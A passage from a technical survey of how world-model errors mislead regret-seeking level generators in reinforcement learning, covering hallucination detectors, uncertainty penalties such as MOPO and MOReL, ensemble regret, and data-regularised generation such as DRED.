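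Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to thin coverage in the training data. In the table, distance from the nearest training examples predicts failures only moderately, though it should predict them very well if coverage explained nearly everything. The number of frames per task predicts almost nothing. Stronger support comes from an experiment in which they trained the model further, sampling all tasks equally instead of in proportion to their recorded frames. The rollouts improved, the model responded more to actions, and all three detectors' readings fell.

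On the 10 held-back tasks, the squared error between the original and decoded images was roughly a hundred times larger than on familiar tasks. The round-trip residual rose from about 1.3 to 3.9, so the detector did register unfamiliar scenes. An image encoder and decoder trained on far more varied video avoided this increase in error, doing equally well on both sets of tasks without further training on either.

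### Collecting data where the model hallucinates

If thin coverage causes the errors, a detector can also show where to collect more data. Hansen and Wang used the world model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences. They chose the sequence with the highest round-trip residual, ran it in the real simulator, and added the recording to the training data. After collecting 50 episodes per task, they trained the model further and used it to plan actions. The scores below are averages over the 10 held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

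| Source of the 50 new episodes per task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| No movement at all | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Sequences with the highest round-trip residual | 0.325 |
| A trained expert | 0.362 |
| A person at the keyboard | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

Random actions without planning scored 0.118. Using the round-trip residual to guide data collection closed a little over half of the gap between no new data and expert or human data, without needing an expert or a person.

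Each score is given to three decimals but comes from only three episodes per task, with no error bars, so the differences are less certain than they look. On the 10 familiar tasks in the same experiment, the combined data did worse than most of the single sources, which may be noise. The planner also starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, so expert recordings may have helped, and recordings without movement may have hurt, through that policy rather than the world model.

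The experiment suggests that a level generator that tends to find the model's errors is useful when its levels are run in the real environment and the results are used to train the model instead of the agent.

### Why good pictures can hide a wrong return

Hansen and Wang judged rollouts by how closely their frames matched the real ones. But a regret score depends on returns, and a rollout with almost correct frames can still have the wrong return.

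Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, measured where in a rollout the error in the return arises. For each imagined rollout of an Atari game, they ran the real game from the same starting point with the same 60 actions. A separate network, trained on real play, estimated the reward from each pair of consecutive frames, real or imagined. They then replaced some of the imagined frames with real ones and measured how much the error in the return fell. They tested DIAMOND, two other published types of model, and a few models they trained themselves, and kept the 44 model-game pairs where the measurement was reliable. The figures are medians over those pairs, with the same number of steps replaced in each row.

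| Steps replaced with real frames | Share of the return error removed |
|---|---|
| Steps around a real reward or the end of an episode | 70% |
| Steps chosen at random | 17% |
| Steps with the largest pixel error | 15% |

In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, replacing about 3 of DIAMOND's 60 steps removed 69% of the error, and replacing all 60 removed 86%. If anything, DIAMOND drew the frames around a reward slightly better than the rest, so looking for badly drawn frames is no better than picking frames at random.

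In most cases the model left out a real event rather than showing it at the wrong moment. On Freeway, one of Liu and Tang's own models reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step, and only 15% when they allowed the timing to be off by up to eight steps.

The way developers train reward predictors can have a similar effect. Suppose a single reward of 1 arrives at step 10. A predictor that places it at step 11 has a squared error of 1 at both steps, whereas one that always predicts zero has that error only at step 10, so predicting no reward is the safer guess. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) proposed this explanation in *DreamSmooth* after finding that DreamerV3 failed to predict most of the rewards in Crafter, a simple survival game. They spread each reward over neighbouring steps during training, which helped on several robot tasks. In Crafter, two of their three ways of spreading rewards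 made the agent perform worse, which they attribute to the model predicting rewards that never came.

That trade matters in environment design because a regret-seeking generator tends to drop levels with missing rewards and seek out levels with invented ones. Liu and Tang found invented rewards in Atari's Boxing, where DIAMOND imagined an average return of 6.67 and the real one was 2.31. Replacing the frames around real scoring events removed only 12% of that error, while replacing all the other frames removed 72%. When DIAMOND's own reward predictor read the frames, though, most of the error was at the real events. Someone looking for false levels should therefore examine the moments when the *model* predicts a reward, including those when nothing happens in the real game.

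*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) includes a case similar to the maze with a wrong reward. In its grid world, the agent sees a coloured square in one room and later earns a reward for reaching a square of the same colour. A world model built on the kind of recurrent network that Dreamer uses predicted this reward hardly better than chance, probably because it no longer retained the colour. An agent trained in that model would learn that any square might give a reward.

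The mismatch between pictures and decisions also occurs in robotics. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) used video models to choose how a robot should push a block. Their regret measure compares single actions, with 0 for the best available action and 1 for the average random one. Decisions based on the 22% of videos with the least pixel error had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. A check that combines the model's estimated error with the coverage of the training data also accepted 22% of decisions, with a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those it rejected.

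Measuring prediction error more carefully does not solve the problem either. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse which of two actions looks better, and that a model with the largest possible transition error can still predict every policy's return correctly.

### An order of checks

A designer can apply the following checks to high-scoring levels. The automatic checks come first, so people only need to look at the levels that remain.

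One can test a surprising moment by returning to a few steps before it and having the model generate the continuation again, with the same actions but new random numbers. Starting this late keeps everything on the screen fixed, so differences in the landscape further along don't confuse the comparison. Ten continuations of five steps each take slightly more computation than two extra episodes of 22 steps.

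This check catches flukes. A coin that appears in 1% of continuations has only about a 10% chance of appearing again in ten tries. The check misses errors that repeat, such as a wall that is always open. It also raises false alarms in games that are truly random, because a correct model of a random environment remains uncertain (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). A model without random sampling gives the same output every time, so the designer would have to train several models and compare them.

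**Shuffle the actions.** Hansen and Wang feed the model recorded situations with actions taken from other recordings and measure how much the prediction error grows. If it grows by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored. This takes one more prediction per recorded step, but it evaluates the model on a task and says little about any one level. (On the held-back tasks, the error of their original model grew by only 12%.)

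To check a single level, the designer can rerun it with the same random seed but different actions. If the reward still arrives, the agent's actions probably didn't cause it, unless the outcome was already settled, as when the character is in mid-jump. The test is most useful with scores such as positive value loss, because scores that measure the gap to a reference policy are already low on levels decided by luck.

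A model can pass the shuffle test and still be wrong about what the actions do. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* warns that a model may respond to its action input but get the direction or size of the effect wrong, or rank the actions in the wrong order. For example, if a model moves the agent two squares per step instead of one, shuffling the actions would still change its predictions a lot.

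Re-encoding the decoded frames gives a round-trip residual, which requires one decoding and one encoding per step. This check isn't available for DIAMOND, which predicts pixels directly and has no such encoder and decoder. Dreamer-style agents normally save computation by training without producing images, and decoding every step gives up some of that saving. No fixed threshold would suit every game, so the designer should compare the residual with those from recorded play in the same game.

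The check catches garbled scenes but often misses errors that produce clean images. When the agent walks through a wall, each frame may look ordinary and survive the round trip. Even the redrawn maze could pass if the encoder has turned the new maze into a clean copy of an old one. For levels that start from a recording, decoding the starting state and comparing it with the recorded image can reveal this error. The spiral maze will probably set off this check as well, so a high reading is a reason to inspect a level rather than delete it.

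**One check is to inspect the moment when the reward arrives.** A reviewer can find the step that contributes most to the score and look at the frames on either side of it to see, for example, whether the character touched the coin. At a minute per level, a hundred levels take less than two hours. A network like Liu and Tang's can do much of this automatically. They used a network only if, on separate real play, it scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure that counts both missed rewards and false alarms.

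This is the only one of the four checks that looks for wrong rewards. It can't reveal a reward that the model left out, because there is no moment when the reward is given to inspect. It also misses a transition that the model got wrong long before an ordinary-looking finish. If the agent passed through a wall ten steps before reaching the goal, only someone who watches the whole episode will notice.

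Running a different policy on the same level also helps. In the Pong study, rollouts looked consistent when each agent's own policy played, because the policy and the model had developed together. The errors became visible when the researchers substituted a controller trained in the real game. They also froze the models and trained new agents inside them from scratch. On Pong's scale from -21 to 21, the agent trained along with DIAMOND's model had scored 19.7 in the real game, and the new agent scored -9.6.

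Other options require more training. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to attach a calibrated confidence to each small patch of a frame, which shows which parts of the frame are likely to be wrong. *HaWMPO* trains a separate network on pairs of generated and recorded clips. The clips include failed attempts by the robot, since an accurate video of a failure is not a hallucination. But the network's training target combines four measures of visual quality, motion and depth, none of which measures the return.

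### Detectors on selected levels

Hansen and Wang tested their detectors on recordings that were not selected for high scores. A generator does select its levels for high scores, so a detector that does well on ordinary data may do much worse on them.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 levels are faulty, and they fill the whole top-20 list. A detector that catches 90% of faulty levels lets two through, which cuts the faulty share of the list from 100% to 10%. But if the search goes on to 10,000 levels, 200 are faulty, the detector misses 20, and those fill the list again. The detector only means that the search has to cover ten times as many levels before this happens. The calculation also assumes that the detector catches high-scoring errors as often as others. It may not, because an invented reward in a clean picture raises regret but leaves the round-trip residual low.

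*Towards Safe World Models* makes the same point about planners, which repeatedly select the most favourable predictions. *PROWL* (2026) shows how far a search can move from ordinary data. It trains a policy to find situations that a world model predicts badly, and limits how far this policy may depart from one that imitates human players. With a loose limit, the policy spun the camera about twice as fast as it did under tighter ones. The model's error was high, but the recordings were of little use for improving it. A detector calibrated on ordinary play would have had few frames like these in its calibration data.

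No one seems to have published the accuracy of any detector on levels that a regret-seeking generator selected. A designer can measure it by replaying some of those levels in the real environment and comparing the outcomes with the detector's readings. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, recommends such a test for any warning signal and suggests rejecting signals with a correlation below 0.3 or an AUROC below 0.65. In a simulated navigation task, disagreement among several models had a correlation of 0.11 with how close the robot was to a collision, and an AUROC of 0.60. Wang's test uses held-out data. For a level generator, the test data should be the levels it ranks highest, and the designer should repeat the test as the search continues.

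## Penalising levels where the model is uncertain

A detector helps only if its readings change which levels the agent trains on. A designer can arrange this by adding a penalty to the generator's objective that lowers a level's priority when the world model is uncertain about it.

Penalising model uncertainty is a technique from reinforcement learning on fixed recordings, and no one appears to have tested it on a regret-seeking generator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* lists the usual level scores (positive value loss, MaxMC and learnability), none of which has an uncertainty term. The score in *Imagined Autocurricula* does not have one either.

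### Subtracting, rejecting and cutting short

Let u(θ) be the uncertainty of level θ, for example the average disagreement among several world models over an imagined episode. The simplest change is to have the generator maximise

$$\text{score}(\theta) - \lambda\, u(\theta)$$

where λ sets how much regret a unit of uncertainty cancels. With λ = 1, a level with a regret of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 0.2. It falls behind a well-understood level with a regret of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which scores 0.25. But a big enough error outweighs any fixed penalty. If a phantom reward raised the first level's regret to 1.5, it would score 0.9 and return to the top of the list.

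A threshold avoids this problem by rejecting every level whose uncertainty is too high, whatever its regret. The designer must also choose how to combine the uncertainty of individual steps. If the models disagree by 1 at a single broken step and by 0.02 at the other 19, the average is only 0.07, so it is safer to reject levels based on the highest value in the episode.

Another option is to end the imagined episode just before the uncertainty rises and keep the earlier part. This suits models whose errors accumulate, and it would stop a generator from gaining through ever longer episodes. In games that give a reward only at the end, however, the shortened episode contains no reward, so the agent's value estimate for the last state has to be used instead. The cut can also come too late. If the models' predictions begin to disagree one step after the agent collects a phantom coin, the false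 reward stays in the score.

### MOPO and MOReL

Both penalties and cuts date from 2020, when researchers were looking for ways to train agents in a model that they could not correct with new data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Their aim was a return that never exceeds the real one. At each imagined step, the model may predict a different next state from the one that would really follow, and the cost of the mistake is the difference in real value between the two states. Adding up these differences along the policy's path in the model gives exactly the gap between its return in the model and its real return. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference at one step is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real outcomes. So if u is never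 smaller than that distance, and λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalties are at least as large as the overestimate:

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi) - \lambda\, U(\pi)$$

Here U(π) is the discounted sum of u along the policy's path in the model. By the same argument, the policy with the best penalised return, $\tilde\pi$, satisfies $V(\tilde\pi) \ge V(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi)$ for every other policy π. It therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable, including the one that produced the recordings.

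With γ = 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 at one step cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. The proof requires an uncertainty estimate that is never too low, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no such guarantee. They trained several networks that each predict the next state and a standard deviation, used the largest standard deviation as u, and set λ by hand.

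*MOPO* bases u on the predicted standard deviation, which is also high when the game itself is random. Penalising it would therefore remove legitimate levels that involve chance. Disagreement among the networks is closer to epistemic uncertainty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later work added such measures to MOPO, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement as the typical choice in such methods. Penalties on epistemic uncertainty are still in use, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which trains policies for real robots.

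In the original experiments, the penalty raised the average score in 11 of 12 combinations of simulated robot and dataset, compared with similar training without it, though scores often varied widely between runs. In the exception, a hopping robot with partly expert recordings, the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. In another test, a robot had to learn to jump from recordings that showed it only running. The penalised agent averaged 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. This result is encouraging for environment design, because a generator is supposed to take the agent beyond the recordings.

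*MOReL* (2020) instead classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a pair counts as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. When the policy takes an unknown action, the rollout moves to HALT, an artificial state it can't leave, and the policy receives a large negative reward, −κ. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this approach truncation, in contrast to MOPO's negative bonuses. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground, which truncation rules out.

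### From the agent's reward to the level's score

MOPO's penalty makes a return estimate more conservative, but regret is the difference between two returns, and penalising both can increase that difference. In the earlier maze, the model wrongly closes the agent's usual detour. The best return is 0.9 and the agent's return in the model is 0, so in-model regret is 0.9, although real regret is only 0.5. Suppose the penalties add up to 0.5 on the agent's path, where the error lies, and 0.05 on the shortest route. The agent's penalised return is then −0.5 and the best is 0.85, so regret rises to 1.35 and the level ranks higher despite the model's uncertainty about it.

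A cautious level score has to subtract the uncertainty of both paths. The reference policy's real return could be lower than the model predicts, and the agent's could be higher. For any reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, MOPO's argument therefore gives

$$R(\theta) \ge \hat V(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \hat V(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[U(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + U(\pi)\big]$$

For the maze, this comes to 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, below the real regret of 0.5. A level with a positive score exposes a real weakness, provided that u is never too low. This two-sided penalty follows directly from the theory but seems to be untested.

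MOReL's negative reward causes a worse version of the same problem. Suppose κ is 10 and, from some start state, the agent enters the unknown region half the time. Its return drops by about 5, while a reference policy that avoids the region loses nothing, so the estimated regret rises by about 5. The generator would then fill its list with start states at the edge of the recordings. Training on them would teach the agent to stay where the model is reliable, but would leave less training for the task itself. For scoring levels, it is better to end the episode without the negative reward.

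The two kinds of penalty also restrain different optimisers. A penalty on rewards discourages the agent from entering regions where the model is uncertain, but the generator can still start episodes there. A penalty on levels restrains the generator, but once a level is on the list, the agent can exploit any model error it can reach. A system may well need both. The agent would train on penalised rewards, while the generator would compute regret from unpenalised rewards and then subtract its own penalty. The generator also has to remeasure a level's uncertainty periodically, because the agent takes a different path through the model as its policy changes.

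### Regret across several models

Converting uncertainty about states into uncertainty about returns requires a good λ. A designer can avoid the conversion by training several world models, computing regret in each one, and taking the lowest value:

$$\hat R_{\min}(\theta) = \min_k \hat R_k(\theta)$$

No one seems to have tried this proposal in environment design either. The following numbers are made up to show how it would work.

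| Level | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Real | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

A generator that used only the first model would rank the false level first. Ranking by either the mean or the minimum reverses the order. The mean gives weaker protection because it still depends on the size of the error. If the first model gave the false level a regret of 1.30, the level's mean would be 0.31 and it would rank first again, but its minimum would still be 0.

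Taking the minimum removes a good level if even one model wrongly closes its maze. If each of five models independently makes this error on 10% of good levels, the minimum removes 41% of them. Taking the second-lowest value instead reduces the loss to about 8%. A false level then gets a high score only if at least four of the five models make the same mistake. In the example above, the false level would score 0.05 and the real level 0.28.

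The choice of reference policy also matters. Suppose each of the five models has a gap in a different wall. If the designer trains a separate reference policy in each model, each policy can find its own gap, and the minimum regret will be high even though no two models agree. Running a single reference policy in all five models avoids this. A policy that has learned to walk through the north wall in the first model earns 0.95 there and 0 in the others, while the agent earns 0.6 in every model by the ordinary route. The regret is 0.35 in the first model and −0.6 in the other four, so the minimum is −0.6 and the generator rejects the level.

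The models also have to start from the same level. A recorded image can serve as a shared starting point, but a latent state usually can't, because separately trained models encode scenes differently. When the models generate terrain that was off the screen, some of their disagreement will come from one happening to generate easier terrain than another, rather than from errors. Averaging several rollouts within each model removes much of this effect.

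Training five diffusion models takes about five times as much compute as training one. The designer can reduce the compute needed for scoring by ranking all levels with one model and running only the top candidates in the others. But if the first model makes a solvable level look unsolvable, the others never check it.

### Errors that all the models share

The false level in the table can be detected because only one model makes the error. If all five models made it, with regrets of 0.80, 0.78, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80, the minimum would be 0.78, and the false level would score well above the real one.

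Errors of this kind are likely when all the models learn from the same recordings. If no player ever pushed against a certain type of wall, the recordings contain no evidence that it is solid. All five models may predict that the agent can walk through it, because players often walked through a similar-looking curtain. Starting the networks from different random numbers can make them fill a gap in the data differently, but their shared design and training can still lead them to fill it the same way.

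More models don't solve this. Suppose the error in each model's regret estimate has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The mean of K models then has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the standard deviation to 0.077, and infinitely many would only reduce it to 0.071. The part that remains is the same in all the models, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it. Training each model on a different subset of the recordings would expose conclusions that depend on a few episodes, but not those that depend on a gap in all the recordings.

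### Two methods from robot training

Researchers who train robot policies in video models have recently tested other ways of discounting doubtful rollouts. People chose the tasks in both studies below, so neither shows how its method would perform against a level generator.

In *HaWMPO*, the network described in the previous section judges eight predicted frames at a time, given the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It produces a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, which reduces the reward R:

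$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

On 50 clips that people had labelled, 18 of them as hallucinated, the network had an AUROC of 0.94. A measure of image quality alone scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

The policies were trained in a frozen world model and then tested on three groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. Average success was 48.7% before this training, 60.9% after training without the hallucination score, and 63.7% after training with it at α = 0.3. The score's 2.8-point gain was uneven across the groups. Success rose from 69.2% to 77.2% on the Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on the Object tasks, but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on the Goal tasks. Raising α to 1 increased success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the policy without this training in 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

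The setting that worked for policy training, α = 0.3, would be too weak for a generator. Suppose a false level has a regret of 0.8 and a hallucination score of 0.9, and a real level has 0.3 and 0.2. Their adjusted regrets are then 0.58 and 0.28, so the false level still ranks first, and it does so until α exceeds about 0.76. A modest discount on bad rollouts helps a policy because it averages over many of them, but a generator that keeps only the top-ranked levels doesn't benefit unless the discount changes the ranking.

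*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks for hallucinations by repeating imagined rollouts. (VLAs, or vision-language-action models, are the kind of robot policy that both studies train.) Its world model learned from a wide range of behaviour but had no data on the test tasks, which makes false successes more likely. A general-purpose vision-language model watches each imagined rollout and decides whether the robot succeeded. For every apparent success, *Dual-Noise Verification* replays the same actions in the world model with new random noise. If the second video shows a failure, the method excludes the rollout from training. If more than two of the eight rollouts in a group fail this check, it discards the whole group.

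The check compares the two verdicts instead of the frames, so harmless background changes don't count against a rollout. The check makes the world model's part of each training step about 1.3 times as long.

| Training | Average success | Success on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 43.4% | 20.2% |
| World model without data on the test tasks, no check | 49.4% | 30.8% |
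| The same with Dual-Noise Verification | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| World model with 10 demonstrations per group of tasks, no check | 54.5% | 30.8% |
| The same with Dual-Noise Verification | 57.1% | 36.6% |

Each average covers four groups of tasks with 500 test episodes per group, so a gain of 3 points is not far above the sampling error. The larger gain on long tasks makes sense because errors have more time to build up. The check achieved little when the model was poor throughout. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the policy's score rose only from 46.4% to 47.2% after training with the check in the model without task data.

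Replaying successful runs would suit a generator that uses MaxMC. On the earlier impossible level, where the model wrongly produces a success in 1% of runs, counting a success only if the same actions succeed again would cut the chance of recording a false one within 300 runs from 95% to about 3%. The check would still miss consistent errors, such as a wall that the model always lets the agent walk through. In a game that really is random, it would also reject some genuine successes, because the replayed actions can't adapt when events turn out differently.

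Wang and colleagues check only successes, because false successes are what mislead a policy. A regret-seeking generator is also rewarded when an error in the model makes the agent fail, as with the closed detour. The generator would therefore need to rerun the agent's failures too, preferably letting the agent choose its actions again each time.

### Experiments in which uncertainty was a poor guide

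In the simulated navigation study introduced earlier, Wang found that an uncertainty penalty made a robot less safe. The robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with a laser scanner. At each step, a planner compared 50 possible action sequences and picked the one that minimised the predicted distance to the goal plus λ times a risk signal. The table shows how often the robot collided over 200 episodes per setting.

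| Risk signal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The models disagreed most in open areas with little data. They predicted moving obstacles well once the scanner had detected them, so disagreement was slightly lower near these obstacles. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

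The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the benefit of the other signals. Each rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and Wang's significance test compares ensemble disagreement against the collision predictor, so it doesn't test the difference between 26% and 34%. The ensemble had only three models, all trained on the same data. Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in position can bring a sudden large penalty. Elsewhere, penalising uncertainty gives more sensible results.

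The study measured whether uncertainty predicts danger, so it doesn't show that disagreement fails to find false levels. A generator needs a signal of model error, and a model can predict a crash with complete accuracy. But false levels often depend on sudden changes too, such as the character touching the coin. Two models can agree on the character's position to within a few pixels and still disagree about the reward. This is a reason to compare the models' regrets, or whether each predicts success, instead of their predicted frames.

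Kim and colleagues object that an uncertainty penalty relies on the model's uncertainty to show where it is wrong, and that generative models can have low uncertainty far from their training data. They cite earlier work for this, but their own experiments with video models offer some support. In one, they compared ways of collecting 300 new clips to improve their block-pushing model. Collecting clips where the model was most uncertain left a regret of 0.38, no better than recording more of the usual behaviour. Choosing actions at random left a regret of 0.31, and targeting gaps in the recordings left 0.30.

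They also compared several cautious ways of choosing an action. The table gives average regret over four domains, on the same scale as before (0 is best). Coverage, the share of recorded clips that depart from a default action, is 0.5%, 5% or 25%. At 0.5%, every method had 300 extra clips.

| How the planner chooses | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction, with a preference for recorded actions | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
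| Mean prediction minus a multiple of its spread over rollouts | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Worst of several rollouts | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Caution based on the spread of one model's rollouts did no better than the simple preference for recorded actions, and it did worse at 25% coverage. Using an ensemble of ten models helped a little at 5% coverage and made almost no difference at other coverage levels. This suggests that repeating rollouts in a single model is a weak substitute for an ensemble, and that even an ensemble may not be worth the extra computation. The comparison is imperfect because the planner in the first row already includes a form of caution.

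CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) bases its caution on the recordings. It compares the planner's choice with each alternative and subtracts a margin from the predicted gain. The margin is the model's average error multiplied by a factor that grows when the recordings rarely contain the actions in question. For two actions with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the recordings, the factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2}}$$

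Suppose the average error is 0.05 and the model predicts a gain of 0.3 from switching to a less common action. If the recordings contain that action 25% of the time and the usual one 75%, the margin is 0.12 and the gain passes. If the shares are 0.5% and 99.5%, the margin is 0.71 and the gain fails, however confident the model is. When a gain fails because the action is too rare in the recordings, CURE collects new clips of it. Where coverage is adequate, CURE can retrain the model with more weight on rare actions or run more rollouts, and these steps account for much of its lead in the table.

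The check is strict, approving 4% of decisions at the lowest coverage and 37% at the highest in the block-pushing task. It assumes that the scenes come from the same source as the recordings and that the planner chooses only the action. A level generator also chooses the scene, so it would need a measure of how well the recordings cover start states and prompts.

### Searching for confident errors

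Subtracting the model's uncertainty from regret shifts the generator towards false levels where the model has a large error but low uncertainty. Early in training, these levels compete with many that expose real weaknesses, but their share of the list can grow as the agent overcomes those weaknesses.

No one seems to have measured how quickly this happens. It probably depends on how closely the generator interacts with the uncertainty estimator. If levels are drawn at random and then filtered, errors with low estimated uncertainty turn up only as often as they occur in the draws. A generator trained to maximise the penalised score can learn to produce these errors, and does so most efficiently if it edits latent states.

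Keeping at least one check out of the objective is therefore safer. With five models, the designer could let the generator use four and reserve the fifth for inspection. If the selected levels have an average regret of 0.5 in the four models and 0.1 in the reserved one, the generator has probably found errors that the four share. The reserved model stops being independent once its results influence which levels are kept, and it can't reveal an error that all five share.

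### Real levels that the penalty removes

A rare but genuine level can look like a false one. Five models might estimate regrets of 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4 for the spiral maze from the previous section. The agent may really be bad at spirals, but the minimum is 0, the same as for the false level in the earlier table.

Suppose a generator's list contains 70 ordinary levels, 10 rare real ones and 20 false ones. An uncertainty threshold that removes 18 of the false levels and 8 of the rare ones leaves 74. The share of false levels falls from 20% to under 3%, but the share of rare real levels also falls, from 10% to under 3%. Any guarantee about the agent's worst-case regret then covers only the levels that remain. The loss is greater if the rare levels are the ones needed to detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal, which a later section discusses.

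*HaWMPO* notes a similar trade-off, since a strong penalty discards experience that is still useful despite visual flaws. For planners, Wang recommends the smallest λ that meets the safety target. For a generator, the designer could try several values of λ, replay a sample of the accepted and rejected levels from each in the real environment, and count the false levels accepted and the real ones rejected. The designer should keep rejected levels with high regret on a separate list for testing instead of deleting them, because the spiral maze will be among them.

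## Keeping generated levels close to real data

An uncertainty penalty doesn't help when the world model is wrong but confident. A designer can also limit which levels the generator may propose, however confident the model is. The strictest limit is to allow only recorded start states, as *Imagined Autocurricula* does. Looser limits let the generator invent levels if they resemble known ones, have a solution or follow rules written in code. The experiments below all ran in exact simulators, so they show which levels an agent should train on, but not how a constrained generator would behave inside a world model.

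### A generator fitted to known levels

A simulator usually allows far more levels than the real task contains. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) introduces a maze task to measure the harm from training on these extra levels. The agent sees only the tiles near it. In the task's mazes, moss becomes more common towards the goal and deadly lava less common, so a good agent follows the moss. The simulator can also build mazes where moss and lava are placed at random or the pattern is reversed. It runs these mazes correctly, but an agent trained on them learns the wrong habits for the real task.

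The team started with 512 mazes from the task. Their method, DRED (data-regularised environment design), has four steps:

1. Fit a variational autoencoder to the known mazes. One of its networks compresses a maze into a list of numbers, and the other rebuilds a maze from such a list.
2. Pick two known mazes, take points between their compressed versions, and turn those points into new mazes.
3. Let the agent play the new mazes without learning from them. Keep a maze if the agent solves it at least once and it scores higher than the worst generated maze on the list.
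4. Train on mazes from the list, using a version of Prioritized Level Replay to choose among them.

The last step limits how often the agent meets generated mazes. The chance of replaying a maze is

$$P = (1-\rho)\big[(1-\eta)P_{\text{known}} + \eta P_{\text{all}}\big] + \rho P_C$$

where $P_{\text{known}}$ favours high scores among the 512 known mazes, $P_{\text{all}}$ favours high scores on the whole list, and $P_C$ favours known mazes not used recently. The weight η rises steadily from 0 to 1, so training starts on known mazes and phases in the generated ones. With ρ at 0.3, known mazes always make up at least 30% of the draws.

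The table shows the share of test mazes that agents solved, averaged over five runs. The unusual mazes have wall patterns absent from the 512 mazes, and they have much less moss. Half of them also have more lava.

| Training mazes | New mazes from the task | Unusual mazes | Mazes nine times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, plus autoencoder mazes phased in (DRED) | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| Known, plus random edits phased in | 89% | 80% | 34% |
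| Known, plus random edits from the start | 57% | 41% | 13% |
| Known only, chosen by PLR | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| Known only, chosen at random | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| Random mazes | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| Random mazes, chosen by PLR | 29% | 19% | 2% |

The two methods that selected freely generated mazes by score (ACCEL and PLR on random mazes) did less than half as well on new mazes as random sampling from the 512 known mazes. Their agents had learned a different task. The ACCEL agents' average return was about 0.93 on the mazes ACCEL chose and 0.27 on the known ones.

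Part of this gap exists because neither method received the 512 mazes. The rows with random edits give a fairer comparison. Adding edited mazes from the start reduced success from 77% to 57%, but phasing them in raised it to 89%. The autoencoder added only another six points, so most of the benefit came from phasing in the edited mazes, which a designer could do without training a level generator.

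DRED keeps its generated levels close to the data, yet its agents solved 87% of the unusual mazes, almost twice as many as agents trained only on known mazes. This partly eases the worry that the restriction removes the rare levels an agent needs, but blending ordinary mazes would still be unlikely to produce the spiral maze from the earlier sections.

DRED's score is the average size of the agent's value errors, as in the original PLR, so the experiment does not show how the method would work with a score closer to regret. In a world model, the autoencoder would produce start images or latent states instead of wall positions. The decoder always placed exactly one start and one goal in each maze, yet up to 30% of the blended mazes had no route between them. A blend of two latent states has no similar guarantee, so the maze results suggest caution.

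A simpler option is to measure how common a proposed start state is in the recordings. Cho and colleagues describe the CENIE method, which fits a statistical density model to the agent's past states and actions and favours levels that lead to unfamiliar states and actions. In a world model, rewarding novelty would push the generator towards states that the recordings cover poorly. But a designer could fit the same kind of density model to the recordings and reject start states where the data is sparse.

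### How strongly to steer towards regret

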